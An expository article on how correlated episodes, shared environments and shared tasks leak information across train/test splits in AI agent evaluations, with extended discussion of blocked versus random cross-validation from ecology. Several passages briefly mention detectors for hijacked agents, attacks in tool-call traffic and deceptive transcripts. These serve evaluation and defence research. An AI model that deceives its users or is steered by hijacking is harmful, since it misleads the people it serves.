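# Correlated data and leakage between train and test splits in evaluations of AI agents

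## How related episodes carry information across a train/test split

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by repeatedly acting and observing the result. It may be a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or a language model that uses a web browser through a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and code that connects the model to the outside world. The agent's environment is the world it acts in, such as a game level, a kitchen, a website or a code repository. An episode is one attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the step-by-step record of its observations and actions. Researchers use trajectories to train agents and also to train detectors, which are classifiers meant to flag an agent that is about to fail, is deceiving its user, or has been hijacked by an attacker.

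To estimate how a system will do on new cases, researchers fit it on one part of the data, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. Most often they use a random split, which ignores relationships between items. In cross-validation, they divide the data into, say, ten folds, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Either way, the score is a fair estimate only if the test items are about as unrelated to the training items as the new cases will be.

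Agent data often fails to meet that condition. Data points close together in time, space, group or descent tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart by a robot's camera are nearly identical, and two attempts to book a flight on the same website pass through the same pages. If one member of such a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the system gets information about the test data during training. This leakage makes the test overstate how well the system generalizes.

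The overstatement can be large. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a dataset that resembles brain recordings, with 30 subjects and 20 short segments from each. Ten-fold cross-validation over segments gives 97.0% accuracy, while leaving out one whole subject at a time gives 71.0%. Both figures are valid, but the first measures accuracy on new segments from subjects in the training data, so it is a mistake to report it as accuracy on new subjects, which the second measures.

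### Neighbouring steps of one trajectory

Information crosses a split most directly when pieces of a single trajectory fall on both sides. Many systems divide a recording into overlapping windows. If each window holds L samples and the next starts s samples later, the two share (L − s)/L of their samples. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses sensor data with L = 700 and s = 1, so neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their samples and a random split puts a near-copy of most test windows into the training set. Increasing s from 2 to 100 lowered precision under the random split by a median of 0.256 across 14 matched pairs of runs, although some of that drop comes from the smaller training set that results.

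Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, address the same problem in a setting where every dependence is known exactly. They train transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to continue number sequences that follow a fixed rule, for example that each value is the sum of the previous two, modulo 127. Any two successive values then determine all later ones. Only 127², or 16,129, such pairs exist, so under this rule a sequence must return to its starting pair and repeat, forming a closed loop called an orbit. Chen and colleagues make their examples by sliding a window along each orbit one state at a time, so splitting the windows at random would put many of the tested transitions in the training data. They therefore list the orbits first and assign whole orbits to training or test, aiming for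 a 70/30 split. Orbit lengths seldom add up to that ratio, so they cut at most one orbit, using the first part for training and the rest for testing, which limits any remaining overlap to that one boundary.

In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a less strict split for one measurement, dividing their data by time step rather than by episode. They studied a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions, and used it to steer an agent between two rooms joined by a doorway. To test whether the model's internal state contains the agent's position, they trained a probe, a small predictor fitted to internal activations. They drew 20,000 rows, each a single time step, from 632,749 rows covering 10,000 episodes. They then randomly assigned 16,000 rows to training and 4,000 to testing, so rows from the same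 episode could fall in both sets. The probe reached an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect prediction. They caution in the supplement that, because of this split, the result shows that position is decodable but does not measure generalization to new episodes.

The row split probably matters little in this case. The 16,000 training rows are spread over 10,000 episodes, an average of 1.6 per episode, and the median episode has 67 steps, so few test rows have an immediate neighbour in training. A linear probe also has little capacity to memorize individual rows. This conclusion is inferred from the numbers, though, and an episode-level split would have settled the matter directly. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses that split for its own probes. It reserves 44 of 442 episodes whole, so adjacent frames of a 30-per-second recording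 cannot end up on both sides.

In some measured comparisons, the leak is small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of optical brain recordings, compares splitting by shuffled trials with splitting by consecutive blocks of trials on 23 tasks. Blocking lowers mean accuracy from 59.9% to 58.6%, but the drop is only 0.3 points when two of the tasks are excluded. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, fitted probes to a random fifth of the positions in a long sequence and tested them on the positions in between. Testing on a contiguous stretch or on other sequences gave similar results, except for one family of sequence generators at high values of its parameter. How much nearby training examples raise the test score depends on how similar their target values are to those of the test examples, and on whether the predictor can exploit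 that similarity.

### A shared environment, task or subject

Keeping every episode whole prevents leakage between neighbouring steps, but information can still cross the split when different episodes take place in the same environment. Control experiments by Li and colleagues separate the two effects. They added a learned cost for ranking plans to a world model, and trained the cost on pairs of steps from logged episodes. With the full log available for training, the agent reached its goal in 97.0% of test episodes. After they removed all 193 logged episodes that had supplied a test start or goal, it still succeeded in 96.7%, so the shared episodes had contributed almost nothing. (The removal applied only to the added cost, since the world model came already trained from a public release.) But all the logged episodes took place in the same two rooms with a vertical wall between them, and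 when the researchers rotated the wall, success collapsed. No split of the original log could have revealed this failure, because the layout was the same in every episode.

*Render the Robot, Generate the World* (2026), which trains a video world model for several robots, tests separately on held-out episodes and on a held-out environment, meaning one from which no episode was used for training or selection. The held-out episodes are validation clips from new demonstrations in environments that also occur in training. The held-out environment is an entire laboratory, which serves as the test set for one of the datasets. No scene, camera, operator or task from that laboratory appears in training.

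Related episodes from language-model agents often share a task. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) trains a classifier to spot attacks in the log of an agent's calls to its tools. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn which tools go with each training task instead of learning general signs of an attack. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Using only metadata about the calls, the classifier scored 0.898 under a random split and 0.640 when no task appeared on both sides, losing nearly two-thirds of its apparent advantage over guessing. When it also had features drawn from the content of the calls, its score fell from 0.992 to 0.891, which suggests that a classifier with better features relies less on recognizing the task.

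Leakage of this kind can also cause an evaluation to rank the wrong method first. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares detectors of hallucination (false statements produced by language models) on questions about scientists. On one subset of the questions, with the model Mistral, a small neural network trained on activations scored an AUROC of 0.867 under a random split, and a detector based on perturbing the model scored 0.846. When all questions about the same person were kept on one side of the split, the network fell to 0.681 and the perturbation detector only to 0.824. The random split therefore favored the network, whose score depended more on having been trained on questions about the same people.

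Some agent datasets contain the overlap by design. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failure while an agent is still working, keeps trajectories separate but ensures that every task in a held-out set also occurs in training. *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of 12,536 trajectories for detecting hijacked agents, has every task template and almost every simulated world in all three of its splits, and states that the split measures generalization across trajectories, not across tasks or worlds. *GRADE* (2026), which analyses runs of agents as graphs, warns that a model's scores may reflect which task was run when runs of the same task fall on both sides of a split. Two of the collections it uses happen to avoid this problem because they hold only one run per task, so splitting them by run also splits them by task.

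### A generator, base model or convention common to all the data

In the cases so far, a researcher could regroup the data and see the score change. Regrouping doesn't help when all the items have the related element in common. For example, one language model may have written all the scenarios in a benchmark, one base model may have produced all the trajectories, or all the tasks may follow one benchmark's conventions for format and scoring. A detector trained on one model's deceptive transcripts might learn that model's turns of phrase, which would raise its score on any test set drawn from the same transcripts.

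DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a software documentation guide to the problem, gives an example from images. Frames from a targeting system have a display burned into them, with reticles and range readouts that tend to appear after an operator has fixed on a target. A classifier can learn to read the display instead of recognizing the target. The display is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the benchmark without being part of the ability under test. Only data from another source can expose it, because the classifier's accuracy will stay high under any split of the original frames but drop on frames from a camera without the display.

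### What memorizing an environment is worth

A small statistical model shows how much a score can gain from shared environments. Suppose the task is to predict some number y for an episode, such as how many steps the agent will need. Write

y = μ + u_e + ε

where μ is the overall mean, u_e is the amount by which environment e departs from it, and ε is noise peculiar to the episode. The environment effects have mean zero and variance τ²; the noise has mean zero and variance σ²; all of them are independent. The intraclass correlation is the share of total variance that lies between environments, τ²/(τ² + σ²).

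Now take a predictor with no understanding of the task. It recognizes which environment an episode comes from and returns the average of the m training episodes from that environment. The average equals μ + u_e plus the mean of m noise terms. When a new episode arrives from the same environment, μ and u_e cancel, and the prediction error is the new episode's noise minus that mean. The expected squared error is therefore

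σ² + σ²/m = σ²(1 + 1/m).

In a new environment, the predictor has no environment average to use, so its best guess is the mean of all training episodes. The new environment's deviation from the overall mean, u_e, no longer cancels, so the expected squared error is about τ² + σ². Estimating the overall mean from E training environments of m episodes each adds τ²/E + σ²/(Em).

Set the total variance to 1 and the intraclass correlation to 0.5, so that τ² and σ² are both 0.5, with 20 environments and 10 episodes from each. In familiar environments the error is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. In new ones it is 1 + 0.025 + 0.0025, or about 1.03. A random split over episodes reports the first figure and makes it seem that the predictor explains 45% of the variance, while in any environment outside the training set it explains none. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

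| Intraclass correlation | Squared error, familiar environment | Squared error, new environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.05 |

In the top row, memorizing does not help, because the overall mean predicts a nearly typical environment better than an average of ten noisy episodes does. A more careful predictor, which pulls each environment's average toward the overall mean, would lower the 1.05 to about 0.98, which is still a negligible gain. Random and blocked splits should therefore differ little, as in *fNIRSAtlas*, when the shared unit explains little of the outcome.

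The model assumes that the predictor can tell environments apart and has the capacity to store what it learned about each. Large neural networks usually meet both conditions, but simple predictors may not. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of capacity across 2,047 tabular datasets by adding copies of test rows to the training data. At a duplication rate of 10%, the inflation in standardized units was 0.37 for naive Bayes, a very constrained method, and 1.11 for an unrestricted decision tree. Exact copies are more closely related than two episodes on one website. Roth had only one dataset with truly grouped data, on advertisement clicks, and the random split raised its AUROC by only 0.01. Roth notes that most public datasets lack the columns that identify groups, so random and grouped splits can't be compared on them.

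### Leakage and its neighbours

Contamination is the special case of leakage in which the test items or their answers were in a model's training data. A new episode in a familiar environment can leak information without being contaminated, and a search for duplicate text will not detect this. The lookup predictor above, for example, scored 0.55 without training on any test episode.

Correlated data can also make error bars too small, which is a separate problem from leakage. Leakage changes the score, but correlation among the test items only makes it look more precise than it is, because the effective sample size is smaller than the number of items. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) examines this in recordings from wearable sensors. At 75% overlap, a recording yields about four times as many test windows as it would without overlap, but far less than four times as much independent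 evidence, even when everyone in the test is new. A blocked split, which puts each set of related items wholly on one side, removes the leakage but doesn't correct the error bars.

Distribution shift, where the cases met in use differ in kind from those in the data, is the problem most often mistaken for leakage. In the variance model, the new environments come from the same population as the old ones, so there is no shift. The error still rises from 0.55 on the random split to 1.03 in new environments, which the random split never tested. If the new environments were also harder, so that the true mean moved by δ, the squared error would grow by a further δ², and that increase would be due to shift. Li and colleagues' rotated wall is therefore mostly a case of shift, since their training data contained one wall orientation and they had made no claim about others.

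Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) draw a similar line in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, and their taxonomy has become a standard reference. They gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together found leakage affecting 294 papers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list that continues their survey, included 648 papers in 30 fields in May 2024. It lists non-independence between training and test data as a fault in 11 of its 41 source reviews. The taxonomy groups eight types of leakage under three headings. The first is failure to separate training from test data, such as through duplicates or preprocessing fitted to both. The second is the use of features that the model could not legitimately have when making a prediction, such as the burned-in display. The third is the use of test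 sets that do not come from the distribution the scientific claim is about, because of errors of timing, biased sampling or non-independence.

Shared trajectories and shared environments fall under non-independence. Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but had images of the same patients in training and test. They count related items on both sides of a split as leakage unless the claim is about cases that are related to the training data in the same way. For example, a warning system that will only watch agents on a fixed list of known tasks can properly use a test made of those tasks, as *PrefixGuard* does. The same test has leakage if the score is used as evidence about new tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the problem is hard to handle in general, because researchers may not know the dependence structure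 of their data.

Whether a split leaks depends on what the score is supposed to describe, and specialists disagree on that point. One camp, strongest in ecology, where data points are related through time, space, grouping and common descent, wants every block of related items placed entirely in either training or test. Its critics hold that a score for a defined target population requires a random sample of that population, and that blocking can bias the estimate. Others would fit the split to the intended use, so that test cases differ from the training data about as much as the cases the system will meet after release. A more recent position, prompted by agents that learn a benchmark's conventions, is that new tasks are not enough and those conventions must change in the test too.

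## The case for holding out whole blocks

Ecologists have long worked with data in which almost every observation resembles its neighbours. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) makes the fullest case for blocked splits. It recommends blocking wherever a dataset has a dependence structure, even if the fitted model accounts for that structure and the model's errors show no trace of it. This is because structured data cause two problems, and the standard statistical remedies deal with only one.

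### Dependent residuals and hidden overfitting

A residual is the difference between an observed value and the model's prediction. If a model lacks a variable that changes gradually across a landscape, such as soil moisture, its residuals at neighbouring sites will be alike. This makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow, as correlated test items do. Statisticians can correct for this by describing the correlation in a time-series or spatial model. They can also use a mixed model, which gives each group its own random effect, an adjustment drawn from a common distribution.

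The other problem is that a model can overfit to the dependence structure through predictors that have no causal effect on the outcome. Suppose the number of pages on a website doesn't affect whether an agent succeeds there, but every site in the data has a different number. A flexible model can use the page count to identify the site, and so associate 212 pages with frequent success and 340 with frequent failure. It then works like the lookup predictor that stores each environment's average.

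Random effects and spatial terms don't remove this kind of overfitting, because they deal with variation that the predictors leave unexplained. Take the mixed model

y = βx + u_g + ε

where x is a predictor, u_g is the random effect of group g, and ε is noise. The usual way of fitting it assumes that u_g is unrelated to x. If x in fact tracks the differences between groups, part of u_g ends up in the estimate of β. Less structure is then left in the residuals, so a check for autocorrelation may find nothing wrong. A random split won't expose the error either, since x is related to the groups in the same way in the training and test data. The relation can fail in new groups, and only a test on new groups will show it.

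### Four structures and their counterparts in agent data

Roberts and colleagues distinguish dependence in time, in space, within groups and by common descent. They discuss only ecological data, so applying these categories to agent data is an analogy, and it fits some categories better than others.

Their example for time is a yearly count of antelope, with rainfall as the predictor. Each year's population resembles the last, partly because of unmeasured factors that also vary from year to year. If those factors are correlated with rainfall, the rainfall coefficient includes some of their effect. In agent data, the steps of a trajectory correspond to the years. But an agent's actions determine what it observes next, whereas antelope numbers don't change the rain, so the dependence between steps varies with the agent as well as the environment. This dependence also doesn't necessarily weaken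 as steps get farther apart, since a coding agent may return at step 90 to a file it edited at step 3. Trajectories are easier to hold out because each has a beginning and an end and can go into the test set whole, while an ecologist has to cut a continuous series somewhere.

The paper's spatial example is an imaginary lizard that spread through an archipelago, island by island, from a single source. Neighbouring islands have similar lizard populations because of that history, and they also have similar climates. A model could therefore predict the lizard's distribution from climate even if climate had no effect on it. In agent evaluations, the counterpart is similarity between environments, such as two online shops built on the same software. This is the weakest of the four analogies, because the distance between two websites has no standard unit like the kilometre and can depend on the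 model used to measure it. A researcher has to choose between shared code, page layout, closeness in some neural network's representation and other options, and each choice would produce different blocks.

Grouped data are the ecological case that applies best to agent evaluations. A hyena's movements depend partly on tree cover and partly on what the rest of its group is doing. If the groups avoid one another and live under different cover, a model can use tree cover to identify an animal's group. Episodes from one environment or code repository are related in the same way, and the intraclass correlation measures how strongly. But an episode is grouped by task template, harness and base model as well as by repository, so a split by repository may leave the same templates, harnesses and base models in both the train and test sets.

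The example for descent is drought tolerance in a tree species, which varies between genotypes and with distance from the coast. If the species spread inland from one ice-age refuge, relatedness also changes with distance, and the distance coefficient can absorb the effect of ancestry. Language models fine-tuned from the same base model are related in a similar way, as are repositories forked from the same code. Version-control software may preserve a fork's history, so the record of descent can be better for code than for organisms. The record is often worse for models, because developers don't always disclose when they train a model on another model's outputs or merge the weights of several. These practices also make the lineage a network rather than a tree. Even in biology, Roberts and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had blocked cross-validation by descent.

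### From the range of autocorrelation to a set of folds

To block spatial data, a researcher first needs to know how far the dependence reaches. The usual tool is the variogram. For every pair of observations, the researcher computes half the squared difference between their values, and then averages the results for pairs about the same distance apart:

γ(h) = ½ × the mean of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over pairs a distance h apart

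Close pairs have similar values, so γ starts low. It rises with distance and levels off at the autocorrelation range, the distance at which pairs are no more alike than two observations chosen at random. The same calculation works for the steps of a trajectory, with the distance h counted in steps. If the correlation between steps h apart were 0.9^h, it would drop below 0.05 at 29 steps.

Software has made this routine. The R package blockCV builds folds by location, environmental conditions or user-defined groups, and its function *cv_spatial_autocor* estimates the range from the outcome or the predictors. *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) describes a typical application. The researchers laid a grid over 152 sewage treatment sites, with cells roughly as large as the spatial range of norovirus concentrations, and divided the cells among ten folds.

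Opinions differ on whether the variogram should describe the residuals or the raw data. Roberts and colleagues treat the range of the residuals as a minimum block size, because overfitting can remove structure from the residuals while the model still depends on it. They therefore advise starting from the raw data. For nested groups, which may have no distance to plot, they advise fitting a mixed model with no predictors to find how much of the variance lies at each level, then blocking at least at the level with the most. For coding agents, that might mean comparing the variance between repositories with the variance between tasks in the same repository.

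A test point at the edge of even a large block may lie right beside a training point. A buffer solves this by discarding the training data within a set distance of the test data. In buffered leave-one-out cross-validation, the researcher tests on one observation at a time and removes everything around it from training. This keeps most of the data in use but requires training a new model for every test point. The buffer can be wider in some directions than in others. If the missing variable is temperature, the dependence may extend much further north to south than east to west, and square blocks would waste data.

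Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, derives how the gap between blocks should grow with the range of the correlation. In an n × n image whose correlation extends over r pixels and then decays exponentially, keeping only pixels a little more than r apart leaves about n²/r² nearly independent pixels. Young proves that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case by constructing an image from r × r tiles, with all pixels identical within each tile, which contains only n²/r² distinct pieces of information. The effective sample size is therefore n²/r², up to constants and logarithmic factors, and the gap between blocks should be proportional to r, up to a logarithmic factor. If the range is 50 pixels in one direction and 10 in the other, the effective sample size is on the order of n²/500, whereas using 50 for both directions would give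 n²/2500. The proof requires the same statistical behaviour throughout the image, or at least within each region, so it doesn't apply directly to a collection of dissimilar websites.

The last step is to assign blocks to folds. Making every block its own fold leaves the most data for training but takes the most computation. If there are fewer folds than blocks, putting neighbouring blocks in the same fold makes the folds very different. Roberts and colleagues prefer to spread the blocks out in a checkerboard or repeating pattern, or to draw many random assignments and keep the one with the most similar folds. After cross-validation, the researcher can refit the model on all the data and report the error from the blocked cross-validation. Roberts and colleagues expect this error to be slightly too high, because the final model is trained on more data than any of the cross-validated models.

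### Whether blocked estimates come closer to the true error

Blocked splits consistently give higher error estimates than random splits, but the higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Roberts and colleagues concede that few earlier studies had checked blocked estimates against the error on truly independent data. They ran simulations in which they could calculate that error.

In the first, they generated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 × 50 cells, on which the abundance of a species depended in complicated ways on four spatially autocorrelated variables. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on each landscape and took its average error on the other 99 as the true error. Random splits gave error estimates that were much too low. Blocked splits and buffered leave-one-out gave much closer estimates, especially after the researchers dropped test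 cells whose conditions had no match in the training data. The range of autocorrelation in the residuals was about 10 cells. Blocks had to be substantially larger than this range, but a buffer only had to be as wide.

Another simulation generated 50 species whose body mass depended on latitude through a quadratic curve, with errors that were more alike in closely related species. In each of 100 runs, the researchers tried to recover the right curve from eight candidates of increasing complexity. Random cross-validation, leave-one-out without a buffer and ordinary regression picked the right curve in only 12–18% of runs and tended to choose one that was too complex. A regression that modelled the relatedness did best, with 60%, and blocked cross-validation also did well. But the regression's estimate of its own error was still too low. The blocked estimates were closer, although those from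 two of the strictest schemes, blocking with five folds and leave-one-out with the widest buffer, were too high.

They also analysed real data, the satellite-tracked movements of 43 female elk in Alberta. Their mixed model had a random effect for each animal, the standard remedy for grouped data, and it still appeared to predict almost perfectly under a random split of the recorded positions. When they held out whole animals, performance fell noticeably and varied much more between folds. It fell no further when they also kept animals with overlapping home ranges in the same fold, so the individual was the right level for blocking. Nobody knows the true error for these elk, so this case can't show that the blocked figure is the accurate one. Agent researchers could still copy the procedure by holding out whole repositories, then whole families of forked repositories, and stopping at the level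 beyond which the score no longer drops.

Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, extended the landscape simulation to many more settings. They counted an estimate as successful if it fell within the central 90% of the true errors. The true root-mean-square error averaged 0.715, while estimates from random folds averaged 0.440 and succeeded in 2% of runs. Even the best combination of blocks and buffers succeeded in only 61%. In the most accurate settings, the centre of the test set was 25% to 41% of the grid's width from the training data. The outcome's autocorrelation range was about 25% of the width.

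Buffered leave-one-out never succeeded in more than 7% of their runs, which contradicts Roberts and colleagues. Part of the reason may be how they averaged the error. If the researchers calculated the root-mean-square error separately for each test set and then averaged the results, each one-point test set would contribute its absolute error. The average would then be the mean absolute error, which can't exceed the root-mean-square error over the same points, so the method would look too optimistic whatever the buffer.

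Both landscape simulations define the true error as the error on a newly generated landscape. This is a fair standard for a model that will be used in new places, but it is also the target that advocates of blocking prefer. *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation* (2025) instead measures error over the whole Baltic Sea for models trained on measurements from parts of it. Its 1,426 synthetic datasets use locations from real research cruises and chlorophyll values that are known everywhere. All schemes with sufficiently large blocks worked well, and the best was to hold out entire subbasins of the sea. Block size mattered most, while block shape and the number of folds made little difference. However, no scheme was unbiased in every test, and large blocks sometimes overestimated the error. Even the best blocks only reduced the tendency to select models that were too complex.

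### Tests on forests and a wildflower

The best-known demonstration on field data comes from Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They wanted to know why published maps of the carbon stored in tropical forests contradict one another even though the underlying models had scored well in validation. They converted an inventory of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries into biomass estimates for map pixels one kilometre wide, and kept 28,225 pixels after filtering. They then trained a random forest model on these pixels, using 9 variables from satellite images and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil.

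Ten-fold cross-validation with random folds gave an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes of biomass per hectare. Variograms showed that biomass was correlated over about 120 km, and most of the predictors over 250–500 km, so nearly every test pixel had nearby, similar pixels in the training set. The researchers then grouped the pixels into 44 clusters up to 150 km across and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, hardly better than the 82 tonnes from always predicting the training average.

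They also varied the distance directly, using buffered leave-one-out. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km. This suggests that even the clusters were too small, since many test pixels still lay within range of the training data.

Further checks showed that the cause was overfitting to spatial structure. The residuals under random cross-validation had no visible autocorrelation, so the usual diagnostic would have missed the problem. A random forest given only each pixel's coordinates, with no satellite or climate data, did about as well as the original model at every buffer distance. When Ploton and colleagues reversed the task and predicted coordinates from the environmental variables, they could locate a pixel to within about 25 km. The predictors evidently identified a pixel's location, much as a page count identifies a website. The same coordinates-only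 test casts doubt on a published world map of soil nematodes, which had a reported R² of 0.86. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 from location alone.

The model predicts more than half the variation close to the inventoried plots, but the maps fill in large areas between and beyond those plots, where the 0.53 doesn't apply.

Cross-validation with blocks of the right size should predict how well a model will do on data not used to build it. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, tested this with records of the field gentian, a wildflower, in Norway and Sweden. They trained four types of model on records from 2003–2018, with 120 settings for each type, and compared the cross-validated AUROC with the AUROC on records from 1994–2002. Variograms of the predictors gave a range of 422 km, so they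 tried blocks of that size and smaller and larger ones. They also tried grouping sites by similar environmental conditions, regardless of location. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely the ranking of settings in cross-validation matched their ranking in the independent test.

| Split used for cross-validation | Mean gap between the two AUROCs | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
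| Random | 0.112 | −0.01 |
| 200 km blocks | 0.072 | 0.04 |
| 422 km blocks | 0.029 | 0.49 |
| 600 km blocks | 0.038 | −0.33 |
| Environmental clusters | 0.014 | 0.41 |

Blocks matched to the range cut the gap by about three-quarters compared with random folds. These figures come from final models trained only on the last fold's training data, which differs between schemes, but refitting on all the data gave a similar pattern. The rank correlations are less reliable because they average conflicting results. With random folds, the correlation was 0.85 for one type of model and negative for the other three. The study supports matching blocks to the range, but it covers only one species and doesn't test prediction in new places, because its independent records come from the same two countries at an earlier date.

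### What blocks take out of the training data

Roberts and colleagues recommend holding out blocks, but they warn that this can remove a whole range of some predictor from the training data, because conditions tend to change along with location, time and ancestry. If a researcher holds out the northernmost block of a continent, the model may have to predict for temperatures colder than any it was trained on. The test then measures extrapolation, and its estimate will be too pessimistic if people will use the model only in familiar conditions. Similarly, holding out a company's repositories when testing a coding agent might remove the only training examples in one programming language.

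They therefore treat the structure of the data and the range of the predictors separately, and a researcher can split by each at random or in blocks. If the data have no dependence structure, splitting at random in both gives the correct interpolation error. If the data are dependent, the researcher should get that error by blocking by structure while keeping the predictors' ranges similar in all folds. Blocking only by predictor values gives the correct extrapolation error for data without dependence, and blocking by both gives it for data with dependence. Testing a coding agent on new repositories that are similar to the training ones in size and language would measure interpolation with dependence. If every new repository were larger than any in training, the test would measure extrapolation.

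Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Roberts and colleagues accept that a random split may be fair for a model that will predict only within the places and periods, or for the individuals, in its training data. Roberts and colleagues also require that nobody draw causal conclusions from the model.

In practice the two choices are hard to separate, as Roberts and colleagues' study of Douglas fir in western North America shows. They trained random forests to predict the tree's presence from climate and split the data by location, by climate or at random. Autocorrelation in the residuals almost vanished beyond about 220 km, but accuracy kept falling when training and test sites were much farther apart than that. Unfamiliar climates had only a moderate effect, so they doubt that these explain the decline. They think it more likely that competition, disease and local adaptation differ between regions, and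 that the model overfitted to local patterns in a way that wasn't visible in the residuals. They didn't test that explanation directly. If it is right, a split by climate alone is also too lenient, because sites with different climates can be close together.

To limit unwanted extrapolation, Roberts and colleagues suggest making blocks no larger than necessary, training on as much of the data as possible and balancing the predictors across folds. In their buffered tests, Ploton and colleagues discarded any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar values of single variables can't explain the collapse of R², though new combinations of familiar values could. A buffer also shrinks the training set, and *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) accounts for this by comparing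 each buffer with the random removal of the same number of training plots.

Some datasets can't be split into useful blocks. If the autocorrelation extends further than half the extent of the data, no arrangement of blocks will make the folds independent. If all the tracked animals move as one herd, no number of recorded positions will show how well a model predicts the movements of another herd. Likewise, a million episodes from a single simulated company won't show how well an agent performs in another company.

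When in doubt, Roberts and colleagues prefer blocking because they think a slightly pessimistic estimate does less harm than unwarranted confidence. That is persuasive when the extra pessimism is small, but their own warning gives a reason it may be large. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) instead judges a split by how far the places to be predicted are from the training data. Wadoux and colleagues (2021) found that spatial cross-validation can be far too pessimistic about a map's accuracy, and they reject it altogether for that purpose.

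## The case for a random sample of the target population

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, begin by defining what a validation score should estimate. A map covers a fixed area, which its makers divide into N grid cells. If eᵢ is the difference between the predicted and true values in cell i, the map's mean squared error is

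(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N

and its root-mean-square error is the square root of that. Anyone who could measure every cell could calculate both figures without knowing how similar neighbouring cells are. The N cells are the target population, the full set of cases that the score should describe. Survey statisticians have long estimated population averages from random samples, and Wadoux and colleagues argue that the same method works for maps.

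### Why autocorrelation does not bias a random sample

In a probability sample, every cell has some chance of selection, and the surveyor knows what that chance is. The simplest design gives every set of n cells the same chance, so each cell enters the sample with probability n/N. When it does, it contributes eᵢ²/n to the sample's mean squared error. The expected value of the sample figure is therefore

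Σ (n/N) × (eᵢ²/n) = Σ eᵢ²/N

where both sums run over the whole population. The right-hand side is the true mean squared error, so the estimate is unbiased. (Its square root comes out slightly low on average, but the difference vanishes as n grows.) No term involves a pair of cells, so the result holds however closely neighbours resemble one another.

Statisticians call estimating a map's error from a random sample of its cells design-based inference. It treats the error at each cell as fixed, so the only randomness comes from which cells are drawn. The ecologists who recommend blocking rely instead on a model of how values vary across space, so they want test points to be farther from the training points than the range of autocorrelation, as in the study by Ploton and colleagues. A random sample may include test cells right next to training cells, but in about the same proportion as the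 map does.

The chances of selection needn't be equal as long as they are known. Suppose an evaluator reviews one in ten of the sessions in which an agent makes payments and one in a thousand of the rest. Weighting the reviewed payment sessions by 10 and the others by 1,000 makes the average represent all sessions, and the evaluator still reviews a larger share of the riskier ones.

Wadoux and colleagues also object to blocking itself. The score depends on how the analyst draws the blocks or sets the width of the buffer, and they consider these choices highly subjective. The aims of blocking also conflict, because test points should be far enough from the training data to be independent of it but close enough that the model doesn't have to extrapolate. Roberts and colleagues try to limit this conflict, but Wadoux and colleagues think it has no proper solution.

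### The Amazon experiment

They tested their argument on a rectangle of the Amazon basin measuring 928 by 1,642 km, or about 1.5 million one-kilometre cells. They treated a published biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error over the rectangle. In each run they picked 500 training cells and fitted a random forest to 28 variables describing climate, terrain, soil and satellite reflectance. They estimated its error in four ways. Three were forms of cross-validation on the training cells: random folds, spatial blocks and buffered leave-one-out. For the two spatial methods they used Ploton and colleagues' code, with an exclusion radius of 350 km, slightly more than the range of autocorrelation. The fourth estimate came from a separate random sample of 500 cells.

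They ran this 500 times for each of three ways of picking the training cells. The separate random sample gave unbiased estimates that varied little. When the training cells were spread over the whole rectangle, either at regular intervals or by simple random sampling, random folds were also nearly unbiased. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in every setting, and buffered leave-one-out overestimated it severely.

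The size of the rectangle explains much of this. If 500 training cells are scattered at random over 1.5 million square kilometres, the average cell on the map is about 28 km from the nearest training cell. Buffered leave-one-out tests the model only at distances of 350 km or more, and practically none of the map is that far from a training cell.

The third method drew training cells in clusters, which left large areas empty. Random folds then gave estimates that were too optimistic, because each test cell had training cells nearby and most of the map did not. Wadoux and colleagues accept that random cross-validation is deficient for clustered data, although in their experiment it was still less biased than the spatial methods. Holding out whole clusters might correct the optimism, but they expect it would make the estimates too pessimistic. The same researchers later worked on this problem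 in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022).

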